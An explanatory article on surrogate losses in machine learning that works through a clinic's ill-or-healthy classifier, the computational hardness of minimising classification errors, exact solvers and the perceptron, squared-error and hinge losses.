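# Surrogate losses in machine learning and what they stand in for

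## What is trained, what is judged and what is wanted

A loss function scores a model's output against the right answer, with lower scores being better. Training a model means adjusting it until its average loss over many examples is small. Very often engineers minimise one loss in training, the surrogate loss, and judge the finished model by another, the target loss. The standard example is classification, where a model sorts cases into categories. People judge a classifier by how many mistakes it makes, but they train it on a smoother quantity, such as hinge loss or cross-entropy, because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise. *Two Losses Are Better Than One* (2023) calls replacing the target loss with a surrogate "a very old idea in statistics and machine learning" and adds that almost any application uses a surrogate of some type.

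Both losses may also differ from what the people who rely on the model care about. The example from here on is a clinic with a model that labels each patient ill or healthy. The clinic treats the patients labeled ill and sends the others home. Sending an ill patient home does 10 units of harm, in whatever unit the clinic chooses, treating a healthy one does 1, and a correct label does none.

### The vocabulary

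The input x is everything the model receives about one patient: age, temperature and blood values. The label y is the right answer, +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. The model outputs a score f(x), which can be any real number, and the clinic reads a positive score as "ill" and a negative score as "healthy". Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, y·f(x). A score of 1.5 gives a margin of 1.5 if the patient is ill and −1.5 if the patient is healthy. The margin is therefore positive when the prediction is right, and its size is the score's distance from zero, where the prediction would flip. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) uses this setting, and much of the theory of surrogates builds on that paper.

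A training procedure chooses from a limited set of functions, called the model class. If the clinic's class contains only linear functions, every candidate model is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, and training picks the weights. The class then does not include a rule that treats both very high and very low temperatures as signs of illness, unless someone adds a measurement that expresses that rule.

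The simplest loss for the clinic is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate. The clinic cares about how the model will do on future patients. Risk measures this as the expected loss on new cases. Under the zero-one loss, the risk is the probability of mislabelling the next patient. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows the distribution that the patients come from. The clinic can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training data. If the model mislabels 80 of the 1,000 patients in the training data, its empirical risk is 0.08.

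Even a perfect model would make mistakes, since two patients with identical records may differ in health. Suppose there are only three kinds of record. Of every 1,000 patients, 700 have a record that indicates a 2% chance of illness, 200 have one that indicates a 20% chance, and 100 have one that indicates a 90% chance. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable label for each input, which gives it the lowest error rate of any rule that uses only the records. Here it labels the 100 patients in the 90% group ill and the other 900 healthy. On average it misses 14 ill patients in the 2% group and 40 in the 20% group, and it raises 10 false alarms in the 90% group. That makes 64 mistakes, an error rate of 6.4%.

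Excess risk is how far a model's risk lies above that floor. A model that called everyone healthy would make 144 mistakes per 1,000 patients, so its risk would be 14.4% and its excess risk 8 percentage points.

Gradient descent is the basic method for finding the weights. A program works out how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For example, if slightly increasing the weight on temperature lowers the average loss over the clinic's past records, the program increases that weight slightly. The method needs a loss that responds to small changes in the weights, but the derivative of the zero-one loss is zero or undefined everywhere, as the textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* points out.

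### Four things that go by the name of "objective"

The word "objective" can cause confusion in this field. In optimisation, an objective function is another name for the loss function, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains, but in ordinary speech an objective is what somebody wants. "Loss" is also ambiguous. Bartlett and colleagues use it for both the zero-one loss and whatever replaces it in training. They acknowledge the ambiguity and deal with it by reserving "risk" for the zero-one loss and giving the surrogate's expected value a separate name.

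At the clinic, four different things could pass for the objective.

One measure is how much a mistake harms the people who rely on the model. Here, a missed illness counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1.

The engineers judge the finished model by the target loss. Suppose they use the zero-one loss, as most would. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) describes it as ubiquitous for evaluation, though engineers rarely base a training criterion on it.

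The training program minimises the surrogate loss. This loss usually depends on the margin, so it can distinguish between models that have the same zero-one loss. Two models that mislabel exactly the same patients have the same error rate, but their surrogate risks will usually differ if their scores lie at different distances from zero. The paired terms "target loss" and "surrogate" are in current use. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026), for example, sets up its theory with a target loss, such as the zero-one loss, and a surrogate, such as a convex function of the margin.

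The last thing to distinguish is the trained model's behaviour, meaning the scores and labels it gives new patients. People sometimes use "the model's objective" to mean whatever this behaviour seems to serve. Someone has to observe the behaviour in the finished model, because reading the loss function is not enough to establish it.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) makes a similar separation, also starting from a medical case. An engineer wants a system that gives good advice based on chest X-rays, some of which show pneumonia, but the only thing she gives the training procedure is a loss function she has chosen. The trained model outputs a probability of pneumonia, and a further step turns that probability into advice.

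### A patient with a 20% chance of illness

For many patients, the distinctions don't change the decision. If a patient has a 90% chance of being ill, "ill" is the more probable label, and treatment also has the lower expected harm. If the chance is 2%, sending the patient home minimises both the chance of error and the expected harm.

For a patient from the group in between, the expected zero-one loss is 0.2 if the model predicts "healthy" and 0.8 if it predicts "ill", so "healthy" is the better label under the target loss. Under the clinic's costs, however, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while treatment has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The clinic should therefore treat the patient, even though the patient is probably healthy.

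Elkan (2001) writes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the essence of cost-sensitive decisions is that acting as if the less probable class were true can be optimal. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate. With the clinic's figures, treating a patient has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of illness exceeds one in eleven.

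Over 1,000 patients the difference adds up:

| Rule | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the 90% group (Bayes classifier) | 54 | 10 | 6.4% | 550 |
| Treat the 20% group as well | 14 | 170 | 18.4% | 310 |

The cheaper rule makes almost three times as many mistakes. An engineer who compared the two by error rate would throw it out.

The surrogate loss affects this patient less directly, by determining which score training moves towards. For a patient who is ill with probability 0.2, the expected value of a well-chosen surrogate is lowest at a negative score. That score gives the same label as minimizing the expected zero-one loss, but the clinic's costs favour the positive label.

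The trained model may behave differently again. Suppose the training data include only ten patients with this kind of record. The chance that all ten were healthy is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. In that case, a model fitted to those ten would estimate such patients' chance of illness as near zero, and a clinic that applied its costs correctly to that estimate would still send them home.

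Somebody had to choose the costs of 10 and 1, and a patient, a doctor and an insurer might choose differently. If a missed illness cost only 3, leaving the 20% patient untreated would have an expected cost of 0.6 and the advice would change. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more broadly that any explicit learning objective is a proxy for the developer's true goal, and that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes by number) for the proxy to match. This is a minor problem for a clinic with two kinds of mistake, but a much bigger one when the goal is for a model to be truthful, fair or helpful.

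### Three gaps

The four items, in order, are the user's cost, the target loss, the surrogate loss and the trained model's behaviour. Each step from one to the next can go wrong separately.

The cost gap lies between the user's cost and the target loss. The clinic has one because the zero-one loss gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. More data will not close it. With ten million records and a flawless Bayes classifier, the clinic would still send the 20% group home, at a cost of 550 instead of 310. Somebody has to specify the costs and use them in the decision. Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as they are and then applying the costs to its predicted probabilities, which requires a surrogate that yields usable probabilities. Standard software does not apply the costs by default. In the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the page *Post-tuning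 the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* gives the default cut-off for two classes as a probability of 0.5 or a score of 0, and describes that default as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". The costs can instead be built into the training loss, but *Misaligned by Design* argues that this can systematically backfire.

The surrogate gap lies between the target loss and the surrogate loss. For the 20% patient, a badly chosen surrogate might have its lowest expected value at a positive score. Training on more patients would then make the model more likely to choose the label that is wrong more often. The remedy is a different surrogate, which mathematics can help choose. To isolate this source of error, Bartlett and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model class that contains every function, so any remaining excess error must come from replacing the zero-one loss.

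The training gap lies between the surrogate loss and what the model does. The clinic may have too few records, a model class too small to contain a good rule, or a training run that stopped at a poor solution. More data help with the first problem, a richer class with the second and better optimisation with the third. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the shortage of data with two curves, one for the risk and a bumpier one for the empirical risk. The risk is lowest near 1.1 on the horizontal axis and the empirical risk near 1.0, so a program that minimised the empirical risk perfectly would still miss the better model. Some writers use "surrogate" for this case too. *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, for example, treats the loss on the training data as a surrogate for the loss on the whole population. Here "surrogate" means only a different loss function.

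Bartlett and colleagues attribute classification error to the finite sample, the limited class of functions and the use of a surrogate. These sources cover the training gap and the surrogate gap, but not the cost gap, because the analysis starts from the zero-one loss. That starting point is reasonable in a paper about surrogates, but a clinic could satisfy every condition in the theory and still treat the wrong patients.

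The gaps also don't simply add up, because one can offset another. Suppose a poorly trained model overstates the danger for the 20% group and labels all 200 of those patients ill. Its excess risk under the zero-one loss is large, at 12 percentage points, yet it gives the clinic the lowest cost of any rule. Fixing the training without changing the target loss would cut the error rate from 18.4% to 6.4% but raise the clinic's costs from 310 to 550.

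How far these problems count against a loss function depends on what it was for. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* gives the practitioner's view: "Machine learning usually acts indirectly." On this view, people minimise a loss in the hope of improving some other measure of performance that they care about but cannot optimise directly. *Misaligned by Design* sets a higher standard, treating the choice of a loss as a problem of incentive design, to be solved with the human's purpose in view. Others read a loss function as a description of what the trained model will try to achieve. The clinic's engineers could hold any of these views and write the same line of code, so the code alone doesn't show whether the loss function was meant to be the user's cost, the target loss, a surrogate that makes training possible, or an account of what the trained model does.

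## Why the number of mistakes is not minimised directly

Suppose the clinic's model uses only the patient's temperature and has a single weight, a cut-off w. Its score is f(x) = x − w, so it labels a patient ill when the temperature is above w. The training data contain five patients. Three were healthy, with temperatures of 36.8, 37.9 and 38.3 °C, and two were ill, at 37.4 and 39.2 °C. As w rises, the number of mistakes changes like this:

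| Cut-off w | Patients the model mislabels | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| below 36.8 | 36.8, 37.9, 38.3 | 3 |
| 36.8 to 37.4 | 37.9, 38.3 | 2 |
| 37.4 to 37.9 | 37.4, 37.9, 38.3 | 3 |
| 37.9 to 38.3 | 37.4, 38.3 | 2 |
| 38.3 to 39.2 | 37.4 | 1 |
| above 39.2 | 37.4, 39.2 | 2 |

The best cut-offs lie between 38.3 and 39.2, but gradient descent starting at w = 37.0 never reaches them. Moving w to 36.99 or 37.01 changes no patient's label, so the count stays at 2 and its derivative is zero. Each step of gradient descent is proportional to the derivative, so w stays at 37.0. The same happens from any other starting point, except at the five temperatures where the count jumps and has no derivative. Adding more weights doesn't help, because the count still changes only when the boundary crosses a patient.

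Looking further ahead doesn't help either. From 37.0, the number of mistakes first rises to 3 in both directions, so a program that accepted only improvements would stay there.

Suppose the program instead added up how many degrees each mislabelled patient lies on the wrong side of the cut-off, a sum known as the perceptron criterion. The sum falls from 2.2 at a cut-off of 37.0 to 2.0 at 37.1, so the program can now determine which way to move the cut-off. In this example, it ends up somewhere between 37.9 and 38.3, where the sum is lowest and the model still makes two mistakes.

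Duda, Hart and Stork (2001), in the widely used textbook *Pattern Classification*, plot the error count for a small linear classifier and call it "piecewise constant and hence unacceptable for gradient descent procedures". In a draft of the chapter, *Linear Discriminant Functions*, they call the training error the "obvious criterion function" for classification, but set it aside because a small training error does not guarantee a small error on new cases, and because the linear rule with the lowest risk is difficult to derive. Because of this difficulty, they turn to related criteria that are "analytically more tractable".

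Gradient descent has many well-known problems, but the same chapter notes that the worst can be avoided because "we shall be constructing the functions we want to minimize". For data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, the only requirement is that the criterion be at its minimum whenever the weights separate the two classes. Many functions meet that condition, so the designer can choose one that is easy to descend.

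### When no linear rule is perfect

A zero gradient rules out gradient descent, but there are other ways to minimise a function. With one weight, anybody can try a cut-off in each of the six intervals and keep the best. With more measurements there are still only finitely many ways for a linear rule to label the training data. For N points described by D measurements, in general position (no accidental alignments), a formula that Cover published in 1965 gives the number as

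2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five patients and one measurement give 10 labellings: the six in the table, plus four more from rules that call low temperatures a sign of illness. A thousand patients and ten measurements give about 5 × 10²³. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 17 million years.

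A good algorithm may not have to check every linear rule. If some linear rule labels every patient correctly, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds such a rule quickly. The problem becomes hard when every linear rule makes at least one mistake, as happens in most real data.

The theorems about this case use "hard" in a technical sense. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. It includes the question "Is there a linear rule with at most k mistakes on these data?", because anyone given the rule's weights can count its mistakes. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer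 scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The results below depend on this assumption, written P ≠ NP, or on a related one. They are also worst-case results, meaning that they rule out an algorithm that is efficient on every possible data set, with any number of measurements.

Johnson and Preparata, in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), studied a problem from political science. The positions of n voters on d issues are points on a sphere, and the task is to find the hemisphere that contains the most points. Its axis is a platform that a majority is likely to support. Flipping the sign of every healthy patient's record turns classification into this problem. A rule with weights w is then right about a patient exactly when the patient's point lies in the hemisphere around w, so the hemisphere with the most points gives the rule with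 the fewest mistakes. Johnson and Preparata proved that the problem is NP-complete when both n and d can vary. Their proof uses only the coordinates −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4, so the problem is hard even when the coordinates are small integers.

In classification terms, that theorem covers linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994), in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*, proved the same for rules with a constant term, and then showed that finding a near-optimal rule is hard too. Their proof starts from a problem called Hitting Set. An example is a hospital that wants as few interpreters on call as possible, but needs at least one who speaks each of its patients' languages. The proof turns each interpreter into a positive example and each language into a group of negative examples. It arranges them so that, for each language, a linear rule must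 mislabel either an interpreter who speaks it or one of the language's own examples. The mislabelled interpreters, plus one speaker for each mislabelled language example, therefore cover every language, so a rule with r mistakes yields a list of at most r interpreters. Conversely, a list of r interpreters who cover every language yields a rule with r mistakes.

Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a list within any fixed multiple of the shortest one. It follows that, under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee on every data set that the number of mistakes it makes will be within any fixed multiple, such as twice, of the number made by the best linear rule. This holds even when every measurement is 0 or 1. For a learner that draws random examples, the assumption is instead RP ≠ NP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomised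 algorithms can solve.

These results left open whether an algorithm might do reasonably well when a very good rule exists, because a fixed multiple of a small number can still be small. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear rule that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some linear rule is right on 99% of them. The theorem holds with any figure below 100% in place of the 99% and any figure above 50% in place of the 51%. The 50% cannot be lowered, because an algorithm can get at least half of the examples right by drawing any boundary and choosing the better of the two ways to label its sides. According to Feldman and colleagues, Guruswami and Raghavendra proved the result independently, and their version holds even when all measurements are 0 or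 1.

This theorem applies only to algorithms that must output a linear rule, and it allows the wrong labels to fall in the most damaging places. If each label instead flips at random with the same probability, efficient algorithms exist.

Later work relaxed the requirement that the algorithm output a linear rule. *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds* (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) shows that the problem remains NP-hard when the algorithm may output a polynomial rule of any fixed degree. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) shows that it remains hard when the algorithm may output any rule, but relies on the stronger assumption that no efficient algorithm can refute certain random logical formulas. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) keeps the output linear but considers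 easier data. It shows that finding a linear rule that beats chance is still NP-hard even if a simple checklist ("ill if the patient has a fever, a cough and a high white cell count") fits nearly all the examples.

The second condition is more important in practice, because nobody selects a clinic's patients to make its software fail. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere or over all binary strings, and leaves the labels arbitrary. Under that assumption, it gives an algorithm whose error comes within any fixed distance of the best linear rule's, in time polynomial in the number of measurements. Real records are not uniform either, so neither result shows how difficult a given clinic's data will be.

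### What the surrogate does about hardness

The theorems apply to every efficient algorithm, including those that minimise a surrogate. Training a linear classifier on hinge loss is efficient and produces a linear rule, so the 2006 result implies that, unless P = NP, there are data sets on which some linear rule classifies 99% of examples correctly and the hinge-loss rule does barely better than a coin toss. Replacing the loss makes the problem solvable, but the solution may be a poor answer to the original problem. The theorems that connect the two problems make further assumptions, such as a model class that contains every function.

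Having a gradient does not make a loss easy to minimise. *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* considers a model that passes a linear score through a smooth S-shaped curve and is trained with squared error. The gradient exists everywhere for the standard version of the curve, but getting within a stated distance of the lowest training error is NP-hard.

The common surrogates are tractable for linear models because they are convex. If the surrogate is convex in the margin and the score is linear in the weights, the average loss is convex in the weights. Any local minimum is then also a global one, and standard methods can minimise the loss. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the zero-one loss is not convex in the margin, but they say this only suggests where the difficulty of minimising it comes from and does not prove it.

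By 2006, convex methods had largely displaced neural networks in machine learning, but that has since reversed. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, even when it is convex in the score, so a surrogate provides a usable gradient but no guarantee of reaching the lowest loss.

### Exact solvers

When the number of measurements per example, d, is small and fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Johnson and Preparata gave an algorithm whose running time on n examples grows as n^(d−1) log n, and they recommended it for d up to about four.

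*Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification* (Nguyen and Sanner, 2013) sets out to challenge the belief that the error count is too difficult to minimise. One of its exact methods relies on the fact that, in two dimensions, the best boundary can slide and turn until it touches two data points without changing how it labels the rest. It is therefore enough to try the line through every pair of points, or in D dimensions the plane through every set of D points. That means 44,850 lines for 300 points in two dimensions, and about 2.6 × 10²³ planes for the 1,000 patients with ten measurements.

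In one illustration with 300 points, 10% of them outliers, the best line makes 39 mistakes, while logistic regression, least squares and the support vector machine (a linear classifier trained on hinge loss) all make at least 61. The zero-one loss is 1 for every mistake, whatever the point's distance from the boundary. The convex losses used by the other three methods are larger the further a misclassified point lies from the boundary, so a few distant outliers can pull the boundary towards them.

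For larger problems, Nguyen and Sanner used approximate methods. One replaces the step in the zero-one loss with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(Km)), where m is the margin and K sets the steepness. Raising K brings the curve closer to the true loss but gives the total loss more local minima, so the program starts with a small K and raises it in stages, each time starting from the previous solution. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, also used an approximate method. They adjusted the weights on random subsets of the data without using a gradient, and reached accuracy comparable to that of a linear support vector machine.

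He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, returned to exact solutions. Their algorithm builds up the sets of D points step by step, and its running time grows as N^(D+1). They ran it on six real data sets and compared its training accuracy with that of a support vector machine, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method:

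| Points | Measurements | Exact minimiser | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 704 | 2 | 97.30% | 96.88% |
| 283 | 3 | 77.03% | 73.85% |
| 975 | 3 | 94.46% | 94.05% |
| 502 | 4 | 78.69% | 75.50% |
| 72 | 5 | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| 89 | 6 | 95.51% | 91.10% |

On these data, the standard methods lost between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points of training accuracy. He and Little also report higher accuracy on held-out data for most of the data sets, so the gain did not come only from fitting the training examples more closely.

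For 150 points and three measurements, He and Little put their method's worst case at 1.2 seconds, compared with about 10¹⁰ seconds, or some 317 years, for Nguyen and Sanner's branch-and-bound method, which searches a tree of possible labellings. This headline comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Nguyen and Sanner's other exact method would need to try only 551,300 planes on the same problem. With a thousand points, moreover, each extra measurement multiplies the growth term in He and Little's running time by a thousand. Exact minimisation is practical for a clinic with a few hundred patients and a handful of measurements, but far out of reach for a model with thousands of weights.

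### Whether tractability was the only reason

Imagine a computer fast enough to minimise the error count for any model. There would still be reasons to use something else.

One reason is that the count does not distinguish between rules that make no mistakes. Without the ill patient at 37.4 °C, every cut-off between 38.3 and 39.2 would have a count of zero on the other four patients above. A cut-off of 38.31 would label a new patient at 38.4 ill, although the nearest patient in the records, at 38.3, was healthy. A cut-off of 38.75, halfway between the groups, looks safer, but its count is also zero. *Linear Discriminant Functions* attributes the choice of a boundary near the middle to the "natural belief" that it will do better on new cases.

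*Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Zhai, Xia and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm designed to minimise mistakes directly. It adds together many simple classifiers to reduce the number of training errors. Once that number stops falling, the algorithm switches to increasing the margins.

The other reason is statistical. Bartlett and colleagues say that surrogates have a motivation "beyond the computational imperative". Some model classes are so rich that, however many patients the clinic collects, there are data sets of that size for which the class can fit any labels. Such a class has infinite VC dimension. If the clinic used one and randomly shuffled the labels of 1,000 patients in such a data set, some function in the class would still make no mistakes. Zero training errors would then be no evidence that a model had found a real pattern, and no general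 bound on its future error could follow from them.

A suitable surrogate can avoid this because it also depends on the size of the margins. If training limits how large the scores can grow, fitting random labels with comfortable margins is much harder than just getting their signs right, so a low average surrogate loss is evidence of a real pattern. Bartlett and colleagues cite bounds of this type for the function classes behind AdaBoost, which, like Zhai and colleagues' algorithm, combines many simple classifiers. They add that, for the classes boosting and kernel methods typically use, the function with the fewest training mistakes does not approach the best function in the class as the data grow, a problem that more computing power would not solve.

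This second argument does not apply to He and Little's exact solver. A linear rule on D measurements has a VC dimension of only D + 1, so the number of training mistakes does bound the error on new patients, with a gap that shrinks as the data grow. For a clinic with three measurements and several hundred patients, the reason to use a surrogate is therefore mainly computational, apart from breaking ties. With a very flexible model, minimising the error count could be the wrong choice even if it required no computation.

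## Squared error, hinge loss and exponential loss

Four of the best-known surrogates for the error count are simple functions of the margin m, and each is tied to a training algorithm. The perceptron criterion is tied to the perceptron, squared error to Adaline (a machine from 1960), hinge loss to the support vector machine, and exponential loss to AdaBoost. The table gives their values for a patient the model gets badly wrong (m = −2), leaves undecided (m = 0), gets narrowly right (m = 0.5) or gets comfortably right (m = 2). For comparison, it also includes the zero-one loss, with a score of zero counted as a mistake, and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy written in terms of the margin.

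| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perceptron criterion | max(0, −m) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | (1 − m)² | 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Logistic, base 2 | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | 3.07 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Squared error usually appears in textbooks as (y − f(x))², the squared difference between the label and the score. Because y is +1 or −1, y − f(x) equals y(1 − m), and its square is (1 − m)².

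An ill patient with a score of 2 (m = 2) is classified correctly by a wide margin, but the squared error is 1, the same as for a score of zero, which gives no diagnosis. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, describe such classifications as "too correct". In their experience, squared error worked quite well for combining simple classifiers, but losses that never rise with the margin worked better. They believe this is because squared error increases for margins above 1.

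The high losses at m = −2 do not reflect how bad anyone considers the mistake either, because the clinic's loss from sending an ill patient home is 10 whether the score was −0.1 or −2.

### The perceptron criterion

The perceptron algorithm goes through the training patients one at a time and changes the weights only after a mistake. With a linear score, a step down the criterion's gradient adds the patient's measurements to the weights if the patient is ill and subtracts them if the patient is healthy. *Linear Discriminant Functions* proves that if some linear rule labels every training patient correctly, the algorithm finds such a rule after a finite number of corrections. If no such rule exists, the corrections never stop. When one does exist and the weights start at zero, the algorithm needs at most (R/γ)² corrections, where R is the length of the longest record and γ is the distance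 from a perfect rule's boundary to the nearest record, with the constant term treated as one more measurement. The clinic can't use this bound to predict how long training will take, because γ is unknown until a perfect rule is found.

The criterion equals 0 at m = 0, so a model whose weights are all zero gives everyone a score of zero and reaches the lowest possible value without labelling anyone. The algorithm avoids this by treating a score of zero as a mistake. Another remedy is to require every margin to reach some positive number b. With b = 1, the criterion becomes max(0, 1 − m), the hinge loss, although the support vector machine's inventors derived it differently.

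### Squared error and Adaline

*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) described a pattern-recognition machine. An operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches, each of which supplied an input of +1 or −1. The machine multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added up the results and a constant, and showed the sum on a meter. In the two-class case, the sign of the sum gave the class.

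Widrow and Hoff state their design objective as "the minimization of the average number of errors", but their training procedure instead reduces the difference between the sum shown on a meter and the desired output of +1 or −1. For each pattern, the operator changed all 17 settings (16 weights and the constant) by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the difference, until the difference was zero. Adjusting for the next pattern usually disturbed the result for the previous one a little, and the operator continued until the differences were small and stable.

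This is gradient descent on squared error. If e is the difference for one pattern, the derivative of e² with respect to a weight is −2e times that weight's input. Since all inputs are +1 or −1, every derivative has the same size, and one meter reading gives the whole gradient. Widrow and Hoff list as an advantage that the derivatives are extremely easy to measure and the machine needs to store only its weights. The average squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, so its graph is a bowl. Widrow already had a theory of how fast a search on such a surface would settle and how accurate it would be.

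Widrow and Hoff's procedure minimises the average square of the machine's error before thresholding, which they knew was not the error count. After thresholding, the error on a pattern is 0, +2 or −2, so its average square is four times the error rate. They assume that the error before thresholding follows a normal distribution with mean zero, in which case the error rate increases with the average square that the procedure minimises. In a footnote, they concede that this argument may fail, because other settings, for which the mean is not zero, might make even fewer mistakes. The paper therefore contains a target loss, a surrogate and an argument linking them, decades before the modern theory of surrogates.

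They also judged the machine by how many mistakes it made. In one experiment, they made 100 noisy three-by-three images of the letters X, T, C and J. After slow training on all 100, the machine mislabelled 12. They then trained it four times on only ten images and tested it on the full set, where it mislabelled 25, 19, 20 and 28. They had predicted from their theory that training on so few images would double the number of mistakes, and the average increase was 91.5%.

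*Linear Discriminant Functions* gives another reason for using squared error. Requiring every margin to equal 1, instead of just being positive, replaces a set of inequalities with a set of equations. The equations are more demanding, but mathematicians understand them better, and the least-squares solution has an explicit formula. With unlimited data, that solution is the best approximation, within the model class, to the probability of illness minus the probability of health. For the patient with a 20% chance of illness, this difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

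A score of −0.6 stands for a probability of (1 − 0.6)/2 = 20%, so a score of 2 would stand for a probability of 150%. Squared error penalizes m = 2 because it treats the score as an estimate that can be too high. That makes sense for someone who wants probabilities, but a clinic that looks only at the sign has no use for the penalty. According to the chapter, the approximation is closest where patients are common, which may be far from the boundary, so the best approximation does not necessarily make the fewest mistakes.

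### Separable data that squared error gets wrong

By the 1980s, neural network researchers were using gradient descent on squared error, which they called the "delta rule". Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, set out to correct a "widespread misconception" that the rule is guaranteed to work for networks without hidden units. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and may pass it through a fixed curve. They constructed data that a linear classifier can classify perfectly but on which the delta rule fails.

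A small version of their construction uses 21 patients with two measurements each. As in the hemisphere problem, we flip the sign of every healthy patient's record so that every score should be positive. Ten of the resulting records are (1.5, 0.5), ten are (0.5, 1.5) and one is (−1, 0.5). The model has no constant term.

| Weights | Scores for the three kinds of record | Mistakes | Total squared error |
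|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0 | 5.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, −0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| (0.41, 0.58) | 0.90, 1.07, −0.12 | 1 | 1.40 |

The weights in the last row have the lowest squared error, but they mislabel a patient whom the weights (0, 1) get right. The other twenty patients contribute nothing to the loss when their scores are exactly 1. Labeling the last patient correctly moves the other patients' scores away from 1, and the twenty small losses add up to more than the loss from one mistake. Adding more patients of the two common kinds makes the problem worse.

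In this example the score is linear, so squared error has a single minimum, and that minimum does not separate the classes. Wittner and Denker show that the failure persists when the network passes the sum through an increasing curve, such as the common S-shaped ones. Each training example's squared error still has only one minimum as a function of the sum, so with enough training examples of the common kinds there is a local minimum that does not separate the classes, and gradient descent that starts close to it will stay there.

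That construction assumes the network can output the target value. When it can't, for example because the target is 1 and the curve approaches 1 without reaching it, a different failure can occur with only two training examples. From some starting weights, gradient descent never reaches a rule that labels both correctly, even though such a rule exists. This happens because the curve is almost flat far from zero, so an example the network gets badly wrong may have almost no effect on the gradient compared with one it already gets right.

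Wittner and Denker then prove that gradient descent in very small steps will find a perfect linear rule, if there is one, whenever a differentiable loss meets three conditions:

- The loss never rises as the margin grows.
- At every margin of zero or below, it falls at no less than some fixed rate.
- It has a lower bound.

Squared error on a linear score violates the first condition because it rises beyond m = 1. If the score is passed through an S-shaped curve that never reaches the target, squared error violates the second. The exponential and logistic losses meet all three conditions, and so does hinge loss except at m = 1, where it has a corner and no derivative. The conditions concern whether the search reaches a solution, not how heavily a loss penalizes one mistake relative to another, so losses can meet all three and still rank imperfect models differently.

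Wittner and Denker suggest that when no linear rule can separate the data, such a loss leads to weights that classify as many examples as possible correctly. They offer no proof. Their example loss, (b − m)² up to m = b and zero beyond, is convex, so the hardness results rule this out in general unless P = NP.

Wittner and Denker also reported a result from Levin, Solla and Fleisher, who found in simulations that a network with hidden units learned about ten times faster with cross-entropy than with squared error. No theorem guaranteed success for such a network, but Wittner and Denker still recommended losses that meet their conditions.

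### Hinge loss and the soft margin

*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) began with a method that worked only when a linear rule could separate the training data perfectly. Among all the perfect rules, the method picks the one with the widest gap between the two classes. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without moving the boundary, so the method fixes a scale by requiring every training patient to have a margin of at least 1. The gap is then 2/|w| wide, where |w| is the length of the weight vector, so the rule with the widest gap is the one with the smallest w·w. The 1 in the hinge loss comes from this choice of scale.

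The reason for wanting a wide gap is statistical. The patients at the edges of the gap, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. Cortes and Vapnik cite a result that the expected probability of an error on a new case is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of measurements does not appear in this bound, so a rule that depends on few support vectors can do well even with a billion measurements.

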